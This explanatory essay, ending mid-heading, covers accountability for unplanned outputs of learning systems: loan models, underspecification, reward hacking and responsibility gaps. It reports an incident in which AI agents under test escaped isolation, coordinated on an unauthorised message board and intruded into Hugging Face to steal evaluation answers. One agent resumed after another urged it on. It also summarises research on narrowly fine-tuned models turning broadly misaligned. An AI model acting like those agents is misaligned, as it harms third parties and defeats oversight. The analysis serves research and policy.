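# Accountability for Outputs That Learning Systems Were Not Explicitly Designed to Produce

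## Rules, objectives and what it means to answer for an output

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. People build such systems because training can find solutions that nobody knew how to write down. For the same reason, the systems sometimes produce results that nobody had in mind. When one of those results harms someone, lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about who, if anyone, should answer for it. The disagreement is easier to follow with an example, such as lending money.

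### One task, specified twice

Suppose a bank employee writes rules for a computer program that decides on personal loans. The program declines anyone who earns less than $2,000 a month, missed a payment in the past year, or asks for more than half their yearly income. It approves everyone else at 9 per cent. Anyone who can read the rules can work out what will happen to a given applicant. Systems of this kind dominated AI development for much of the twentieth century, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. They are comparatively predictable, since the same input gives the same output.

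Now suppose that the bank writes no rules about who gets a loan. It supplies records of 200,000 past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and sets an *objective*, a measurable goal for the system. Here the goal is to predict defaults accurately, as measured by a penalty. For each past loan, the model computes a probability p that the borrower will default. The penalty is −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower repaid. A forecast of 10 per cent therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 if the borrower repaid and 2.30 if the borrower defaulted, so confident mistakes carry large penalties. Training changes the model's internal numbers in small steps, each meant to lower the average penalty, until the average more or less stops falling.

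The bank's staff also set the *permitted decision parameters*, which are limits set in advance on the inputs the system may use, the actions it may take and the range of its outputs. This model may use income, bank deposits and repayment history, but not race, religion or address. It may approve an application, decline it or pass it to a person. It may approve only when the predicted chance of default is below 8 per cent, and the interest rate must be between 6 and 14 per cent. An *objective-based system* is one for which people specify an objective and permitted decision parameters, and which learns its behaviour.

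| | Written rules | Objective with permitted decision parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers decide | Every condition for refusal, and the price | What counts as success, which records to learn from, which facts the system may read, which actions and prices are open to it |
| What learning settles | Nothing | How much each fact counts and in which combinations, and so who gets a loan |
| Where to look after a refusal | The line that applied | A large set of learned numbers, none of which anyone picked |

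Designers still have plenty to decide in the right-hand column. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares the change to naming a destination instead of a route, and points out that in every kind of machine learning a person chooses the goal before any learning starts. The choice of records also matters. A bank that turned farm workers away for twenty years has no records of farm workers repaying loans, so its model will learn little about them however good the objective is.

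Nor is the objective the same thing as what the bank wants. The European Commission, in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), separates a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider has in mind. The bank wants a profitable loan book, customers who come back and no trouble with the regulator. The penalty formula measures the accuracy of predictions about default and nothing else. (The same guidelines explain the EU's own line between rules and learning. The AI Act does not cover software "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons", though it does take in expert systems that reason from knowledge encoded by specialists, so the legal category is wider than that of objective-based systems.)

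Real lenders mix the two methods. Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, used both, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's investigation of the firm. Until June 2023, the company used "Knockout Rules" to reject every applicant without at least a green card. For refinancing, it used a scorecard of features that people had selected and weighted. Until September 2017, one of these features was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college fail to repay. The company then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions.

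The Attorney General alleged that the college variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones; Earnest denied the allegations. The variable describes colleges, not races, and a person chose both the variable and its weight. Rules written by hand can therefore also have effects that their wording does not show. In a learning system, moreover, no person chooses the weights.

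### Outputs that nobody considered

At the imaginary bank, a payroll company has started paying shop workers every evening instead of once a month. The bank's records contain almost nobody on daily pay. Frequent small deposits in those records mostly belonged to people borrowing from friends to get through the month, many of whom defaulted. So the model declines a supermarket worker who has held the same job for ten years. Her daily wages are an *unanticipated input*, a situation that neither the training data nor the designers' plans covered. The refusal is an *unspecified output*, an output that no person explicitly considered before the system produced it.

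A learned model may give a sensible answer to an input nobody anticipated, and it may give an odd answer to an ordinary applicant because training has made the model rely on some combination of facts that no one thought to examine. With twenty facts about each applicant, each sorted into ten bands, there are 10^20 possible applications. A few written rules determine the result for all of them in advance, but finding out what a learned model will do with an application generally requires running it. Most outputs that nobody predicted are harmless, and some are the reason for using the system. The Law Commission recalls a game in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won with a strategy that expert observers had thought unwise.

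A coding error, by contrast, departs from an instruction that somebody gave. If a programmer types "more than $2,000" where the rules say "less than", there is a correct version to restore. The model that refused the supermarket worker contains no such error. Training did lower the penalty, the program ran as its programmers intended, and no document specifies what it should have done with daily wages. A written rule that demanded a single monthly deposit of $2,000 would also refuse the same worker, but someone could then find the line responsible, and probably the person who wrote it.

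Deliberate misuse is also outside the problem. An applicant who forges payslips, or a manager who enters false data to exclude a neighbourhood, intends the output, so it is obvious whom to blame. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement published in July 2026, also covers only non-deliberate harms.

### Five things that answering can mean

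Three parties helped produce the refusal. The *developer*, say a software company, trains the system. The *deployer*, here the bank, puts it into service. The *user*, here the loan officer who submits the worker's application, gives it a particular task. The worker has none of these roles. Real supply chains are often longer. The Law Commission's list includes firms that prepare data, adapt a ready-made model to a special task, build the surrounding software or sell the finished product. One company may also have several roles, as Earnest did when it designed its own models and used them to lend money.

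Asking which of them should answer for the refusal combines several questions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys what accountability means in law, public administration and other fields, and cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Five meanings are enough to discuss the loan refusal.

To answer for an output can mean to **explain** it, by giving reasons to someone entitled to them. American law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision, but the lender may not know them, and the software company may be better placed to find out. At Earnest, the Attorney General alleged, staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out factors the models used, and when the real reason was missing they picked another. When the software that generated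 reasons automatically failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, with no insight into the model. Explanation by itself is a fairly weak form of accountability. Fox, one of the scholars in Cranefield and Oren's survey, calls it "soft" until someone also has the power to impose sanctions or compensation.

**Taking blame** is a moral matter. It implies that a person acted badly and that others may fairly resent it. The bank's head of lending might deserve blame for skipping the tests to meet a launch date, for example. If everybody was careful, it is hard to say who deserves it.

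**Paying** means compensating for the loss. If the worker borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate and is $900 worse off, the bank could pay her, as could its insurer, or the software company under its contract with the bank, even if none of them behaved badly. **Being punished** means bearing a penalty for one's own wrongdoing. A fine or the loss of a licence may hurt the bank a good deal without compensating the worker.

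That leaves **correcting the system**, which here includes reconsidering her application and changing the model so that it does not refuse the next person on daily pay for the same reason. The bank can switch the model off immediately, but perhaps only the software company can retrain it. The Law Commission describes the same split in medicine, where a healthcare provider can stop using a diagnostic tool but may have had little control over its design.

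Earnest answered for its lending in only some of these senses. Under the settlement that the Attorney General's Office made public on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the company paid $2.5 million and agreed to correct its practices, but it admitted nothing and no court punished anyone. The Attorney General may spend the money on consumers or put it into the state's general fund, so the people Earnest turned down may receive none of it. The company also had to keep school rank and the Cohort Default Rate out of its models, give up the green-card rule and test its models for fair lending every year.

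### The legal terms

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The supermarket worker would have to show that the bank or the software company owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused her loss. She would also have to show *foreseeability*, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm. The Law Commission notes that the exact mechanism need not have been foreseeable.

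*Strict liability* does not require proof of carelessness or intent. It usually applies to unsafe products, not refused loans. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains that a manufacturer, including one that makes AI products, can be liable for an unsafe defect without any inquiry into whether an identifiable failure caused it.

*Vicarious liability* is one party's liability for a wrong committed by another who acts for it, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. If the loan officer negligently misused the system, the bank could be vicariously liable for the officer's negligence. It could not be vicariously liable for the system itself, at least in English law as the Taskforce reads it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises the reasoning in *AI and liability* (2026): vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable for the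 harm, and an AI is not a legal person.

Most crimes and some private claims also require a *mental element*, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. A witness, for example, commits perjury only by making a statement they know to be false or do not believe to be true. When an AI system produces the false statement, a court has to look for the knowledge in a person or a company, not in the model.

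If the developer, the bank and the loan officer were all careful, the worker's case may therefore be what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for being blamed. Views differ on who should answer for an unspecified output. Some hold that nobody can fairly be blamed for it, while others hold responsible the people who chose the objective and released the system. A third view would make whoever profits from the system pay for the harm regardless of fault, and a fourth would treat what the system does as binding on the organisation that uses it. The most radical proposal would place legal duties on the AI system itself.

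## How learning systems respond to what nobody planned for

A learning system can produce an output that nobody considered in two ways. It may receive an input that nobody anticipated, as the bank's model did when a supermarket worker on daily wages applied for a loan. Or it may reach its objective by a means its designers never thought of, even on a task they fully understood. A few thousand records of workers on daily pay would probably have prevented the bad refusal, but extra records help much less when a system has found an easy way to get a high score.

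### What training settles and what it leaves open

The bank's penalty for bad forecasts is one instance of a general formula. Write x for an input, y for the correct answer, f(x) for the model's output and ℓ for the penalty on a mismatch between them. Training searches for a model f that makes this quantity small:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

E stands for the average. P is the *training distribution*, the kinds of case the training records come from, each weighted by how often it occurs. For the bank, P is its past borrowers. Nobody can compute the average over P exactly, so the software uses the average over the 200,000 records. The developers then check the model on records they kept out of training.

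*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) likens a good result on that check to a contract that covers only average performance on future cases from P. Cases that never occur in P don't affect this average, however the model answers them. Rare cases barely affect it. For example, a penalty of 2.30 on one record in 200,000 raises the average penalty by about 0.00001.

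A toy example makes the gap visible. Suppose the training data consist of three points, where the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the correct answers 0, 1 and 2. Here are two models that fit them:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

The extra product in g is zero at each of the three training points, so both models have a penalty of zero. At 3 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and g returns 9.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
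|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 28 |
| g with outputs capped at 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Other models fit the data too. Multiplying the extra product by (v − 3)/6, for any number v, gives a model that still fits the data perfectly and returns v at 3, so the data don't rule out any answer at 3. Most people would choose f because it is simpler. Many learning methods also tend towards simple functions, which is a large part of why they work as well as they do. But this tendency comes from the design of the model and the training procedure, not from the three points, which more complicated functions fit equally well.

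The last row of the table adds a permitted decision parameter, a cap of 5 on the output. If the correct answer at 3 is 3, the capped g returns 5, which is permitted but still wrong, though the cap reduces the error from 6 to 2. If the correct answer is 9, however, the cap makes it unreachable. The cap limits the size of an output but has no bearing on whether the output is correct. Similarly, the bank's limits on interest rates will stop the model from charging anyone 40 per cent, but they cannot show whether 13 per cent is a fair price for someone on daily wages, and they always permit a refusal.

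### Identical training, different models

Real training has the same looseness. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on the standard check. To see how much such models differ outside that check, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs with the same software. They varied only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting values, among other things.

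On ordinary test photographs, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. On pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies picked at random disagreed about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

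A medical example from the same work is closer to the bank's problem. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for a random starting point, varied more on images from a type of camera they hadn't been trained on than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

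A developer who trains once and releases the result has in effect picked one of these models at random. The model's behaviour on the unfamiliar camera depends partly on a number that nobody chose for a medical reason, which makes it harder to trace every output to a decision.

Some failures have a simpler cause. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs, so a model had to use it to get the best possible score. Every well-trained copy would share that defect, and someone looking through the photographs might spot it. Differences between random seeds, by contrast, only show up if the developers test several copies on cases outside the training distribution.

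The image models are old now, but the problem remains. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86 per cent of medical-imaging papers on classification had more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly claiming that one model beats another. That estimate left out variation between seeds. In simulations that include it, a paper needs even stronger evidence to support such a claim. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares models with an ideal predictor on a statistical task where the ideal can be computed. On familiar data, the models' error was within 3 per cent of the ideal. After a shift in the data, their error grew twelve- to fifteenfold. Part of that growth occurred because the problem became harder even for the ideal predictor, but the models' error was now 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal.

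With language models, it is harder even to list what might shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives new laws, software tools and dialects as examples, along with changes in what people use the model for. A chatbot that summarises tax law correctly in March can be wrong in April if the law changes, even when users phrase their questions the same way.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model built to show how badly generalization can fail. The researchers first trained it to imitate two invented characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and declines to answer if they are labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model responded as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding correct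 answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of characters, where character i appears with probability wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. The model's average reward is the sum of the terms wᵢrᵢ, and training raises it by moving probability towards the characters with the highest rᵢ. What a character does on other tasks is not part of rᵢ, so training does not select for or against it. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their model to fail in this way and warn that natural failures may look quite different. Their result proves that such failures are possible but does not show how common they are.

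Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Unexpectedly, it also began to recommend crimes and assert that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

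The effect did not appear when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. The faulty code therefore cannot be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers is what matters. The test questions were ordinary, and in one a user complained of being bored. The programming data contained nothing like them, so the training objective did not constrain how the model's answers to them would change.

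### What a system can do with an unfamiliar input

Better planning would prevent some surprises, but *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why it cannot prevent them all. People will invent things after the system goes into service, and customers will take it to places its developers have never seen. Developers ignore some unlikely events to save money, and attackers look for what the developers missed. There are also far too many combinations to test. Hilbert cites an estimate that a single full-length prompt to GPT-4, now retired, could take some 10^640,000 forms.

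Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) also argue, in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, that faults from overlooked scenarios are inescapable, since any real environment is richer than a model of it. Formal checking may prevent coding errors, provided somebody has written down the right requirements, but it cannot rule out these faults. On that view, the useful question for designers is what the system will do in situations they did not plan for.

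Unless someone arranges otherwise, a learned model **extrapolates**. It performs its usual calculation on the unfamiliar input and returns a result in the same format, and often with the same apparent confidence, as any other. This is often fine, since a model that could handle only the cases in its records would be little more useful than a list of them. But the bank cannot tell a good extrapolation from a bad one by looking at the output, and the supermarket worker's refusal looked like every other refusal.

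A system can also **detect** that an input is unfamiliar and **abstain**, which means giving no answer. That protects the applicant from a bad decision but leaves her without one, so the system usually has to **hand over to a person**. Marron and colleagues list what the designers must settle first, including who should be called, what skills that person needs and what information the system should pass on. A loan officer who receives only the words "unusual application" and a default forecast of 31 per cent will very likely copy the forecast, whereas an officer who can also see ten years of wages from the same supermarket can make a decision.

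Sometimes a little investigation is better than any of these. Marron and colleagues imagine a delivery robot whose path through a factory yard is blocked by a large object. The robot might consult an image database, or nudge the object gently to find out whether it is an empty box. Similarly, the bank could ask for a payslip.

The remaining option is to **fall back on a safe action** without working out what the input means. Marron and colleagues suggest rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". The safe action depends on the setting. A factory vehicle may need to stop completely, whereas a car on a motorway should slow down, since a sudden stop could cause a crash.

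Lending has no such neutral action. If the model refuses every unfamiliar applicant, the bank risks none of its money, but applicants are denied loans because the model can't assess them reliably; if it approves them, the bank bears any losses. Somebody at the bank or the software company decided in advance who would bear the consequences, even if they never thought of daily wages and would have called the setting a technical default.

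### The price of noticing

A system can abstain on an unanticipated case only if it detects the case, and when such cases are rare, checking the alarms takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are of a kind nobody anticipated. A detector that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones will raise 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, and miss 5 cases. Fewer than 2 in every 100 alarms are real. At ten minutes each, the 5,090 alarms would take one loan officer about 21 working weeks, and the officer may read less closely after the first few weeks of mostly harmless files.

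The bank can make the detector stricter, but a setting that flags only 0.1 per cent of ordinary applications might catch only 60 per cent of the unanticipated ones.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated applications caught | 95 | 60 |
| Unanticipated applications missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | about 38% |

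The strict setting saves some twenty weeks of work but lets 35 more strange cases through. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed case can do. The strict setting may be reasonable for small loans, while 5,000 false alarms could be acceptable for a system that reads cancer scans. The bank has to use its own judgment, and a court or regulator could later ask who made the choice and why.

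Detectors score how unfamiliar an input is. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reviews the usual methods. The simplest uses the model's confidence, because the top probability that a classifier assigns tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Another measures how far the input lies from groups of training examples in the model's internal representation. A third, the energy score, combines the raw scores for all possible answers instead of using only the top one. Developers can also train a detector on a large collection of outliers, but it will include only those that someone managed to collect. The confidence method can miss unfamiliar inputs. The supermarket worker's frequent small deposits looked very much like those of people who had defaulted, so the model may have been quite confident in that case.

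*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies other cases, where circumstances change but the text a language model receives contains no sign of it. Correcting only for the visible changes can then make the model look better than it is. For example, two loan applications might match word for word even though one applicant's employer is about to close, and no detector that reads only the applications could tell them apart.

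The bank may instead watch for changes across its applicants as a whole. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that this too has limits. Companies monitor the inputs because the correct answers often arrive late or never (a borrower may take years to default), but a change in the inputs does not show whether the model has become worse. A sudden rise in small deposits could mean that more employers pay daily, or that a faulty data feed has begun to split monthly salaries into pieces.

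Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on older data whose answers are known, to estimate how well the model is performing now and how much a repair would help. In their experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally improved both estimates. A bank that did this would learn about broad trends but might still miss one woman with an unusual payslip.

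### Unexpected means to a stated objective

A system can also go wrong while doing well by the measure it was given. Sileno and colleagues give the example of someone who wants fish and asks a planning program for the best way to catch them. The program's reward rises with the quantity of fish and falls with the effort, so it recommends using bombs.

If a fishing program's reward is the kilograms caught minus ten times the hours worked, a day with nets that brings in 100 kilograms for 6 hours of work scores 40. An hour with explosives that brings in 90 kilograms scores 80. The program makes no mistake in choosing explosives, because fishing is a familiar problem, its data are accurate and 80 is more than 40. The person who wrote the formula left out the reef and next year's fish. They can add a rule against explosives, but the highest-scoring remaining plan may then involve poison.

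Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In a well-known example from a boat-racing game, a trained program circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Unlike the objective in the polynomial example, which did not cover the input 3, the boat's objective was clear but was a poor substitute for winning the race.

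More capable systems make the problem harder because they search better and find more of the plans that the designers failed to exclude. The same search also finds good ideas. If designers permitted only the methods they had already thought of, they would prevent the system from using bombs, but also from proposing a better net.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's full account. The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at finding and using software flaws. Each task required the model to attack a specified piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag.

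OpenAI also set limits on the agents, which are copies of a model that can carry out actions on a computer. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an isolated environment whose only network access was for installing software packages. The agents had no permission to communicate with agents working on other tasks. But OpenAI had left out some protections it applies to its public products, including filters against dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

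The agents got past the isolation, set up an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and began to look for solutions to the test on other companies' systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline Hugging Face later published. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with this test or a related one. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation by stealing its answers.

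The intrusion into Hugging Face failed even as cheating, because it raised no agent's score. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from material on the internet. But some had also read ExploitGym's published grading rules, under which a flag counts only if the agent found it through the intended flaw. In their written reasoning, these agents treated the flag as insufficient, and they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agent had found the flag.

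One likely reason the agents persisted is that they had no approved way to give up on a task they could not solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of the 198 may have had no solution. Agents that reasoned for longer also tried riskier things. During one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to find hidden files or grading code had become more common, and training then reinforced them. No one at OpenAI wrote an instruction to break into another company's computers, but OpenAI ran the training that rewarded smaller versions of the same behaviour.

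Besides score-seeking, OpenAI blames the spread of goals between agents, some of which dropped their own tasks to gather access for what they called the "swarm". One agent wrote in its reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face and that it should do no unauthorised harm. It paused, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Other agents, copies of the same model working under the same objective, took no part and described the activity in their reasoning as unethical.

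The incident also shows a weakness in permitted decision parameters that is not visible in the polynomial example. There, the limit is an arithmetic cap of 5, which g cannot exceed however it was trained. The OpenAI models were isolated by software that had flaws of its own, and they had been assigned to find flaws in software. A limit on a system that can find such flaws holds only as long as the system cannot break it.

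Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company whose models did the damage. However, Hugging Face reconstructed its part independently, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion before Hugging Face knew whose models were responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside check on OpenAI, based on six days of work at its premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

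OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. Its alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the last recovered action against Hugging Face. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

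OpenAI's remedies are mostly versions of the responses available to the bank. It is training models to recognise a broken or impossible task and rewarding them for then asking for clarification or stopping, so an agent on one of the 198 tasks can score well by doing either. Its graders increasingly assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Some of those pauses will interrupt harmless research, and OpenAI will bear that loss.

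## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines such as lifts, toy robots and Mars rovers. With an ordinary machine, he writes, people know whom to hold responsible. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible.

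Some accidents have always fallen outside this scheme. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases routine.

### The argument in steps

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
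2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines have this control, because they can predict what the machine will do.
3. A learning machine, particularly one that goes on learning in use, acts on rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or can fully check. They cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
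5. The machine is not a fit target for blame.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias does not argue for step 5, which later philosophers supplied. He sets aside the question of whether machines are truly intelligent because the gap concerns the people around them.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

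Matthias describes programmers as losing control by degrees, depending on the method. A programmer who writes every line can find any error and fix it. In an expert system, the software searches through stored rules in an order the programmer may not know, but the programmer can still read the rules and correct them. A neural network has no such rules, so its makers can only try test inputs and infer what it has learned from the answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and keeps what works, adds another difficulty if it continues in use, because the system keeps changing and test results go out of date. The lift has to make some mistakes to learn, and its designer has to permit them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program itself. Finally, autonomous agents act where their creators may not be watching, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

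The bank's loan model is a milder case than the lift. It stops learning before release, so the bank can at least test the exact version it will use. Matthias also says little about the objective, which a person still chooses.

### Why the machine cannot take the blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

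Sparrow argues that if the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon might choose wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. Even without a warning, the more the system learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow accepts that the commanding officer is responsible for the weapons of 2007, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He does not extend this to a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it attacks.

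The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that others take seriously. For a machine to be punished in this sense, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong if we later found it innocent. Destroying a drone does not meet that test, and neither does a penalty in training, which is only a number. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the blame.

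*No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, adds that AI systems have no consciousness or concept of punishment, and that better engineering will not change this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) agrees about present systems but does not rule out future ones that could feel pain. Feeling pain would still not be enough to make them morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for breaking a vase.

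*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates blame from compensation, which Matthias mostly treats together. Strict liability or an insurance fund could compensate victims even if nobody was at fault. Retributive blame, the kind that makes a person deserve punishment, requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and Danaher expects that makers of highly autonomous robots will often have shown none of these. People will still want to punish somebody when a robot kills. Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*.

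Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution might see no gap in such a case, because no guilty person escapes punishment. He worries that people who still want someone punished may pick a scapegoat, or lose trust in courts that find nobody to convict. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to focus on reducing harm.

Experimental results on whom people blame are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants read about AI systems committing moral violations. They judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), however, participants still held developers causally responsible when an AI had the leading role. If that is typical, the public will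 often direct its anger at a person, and the harder problem will be deciding whether that person deserves it.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term "responsibility gap" conflates several problems. They call Matthias's problem the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. Their example is a road crash involving an automated driving system. The crash was avoidable, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it.

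The *moral accountability gap* is a loss of people's ability to explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. The *public accountability gap* is a similar loss among government officials, who owe citizens explanations. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes. The *active responsibility gap* concerns future harm. People who build or use AI may not recognise their duty to prevent it, or may lack the skill or motivation to do so. A technology manager may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that limiting their effects on privacy is not her job.

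Only the culpability gap supports the view that nobody is to blame. The manager in the last example may well deserve blame for ignoring harms she ought to have considered. The poorly explained refusals alleged at Earnest would be a failure to explain decisions, whoever was at fault.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that culpability gaps are older than machine learning. Large organisations have long produced harms to which many people contributed a little, a situation philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. But individuals can still be to blame for such harms. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted the captain's cabin with lights. Several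 people were to blame, although it was hard to say how much blame each deserved.

Arguments about today's AI agents sometimes blur this distinction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's reasoning to them because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. It was also hard to blame any one individual in the ferry case. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap AI seems to create is always a problem of many hands or of group responsibility.

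### Predicting the output or only its kind

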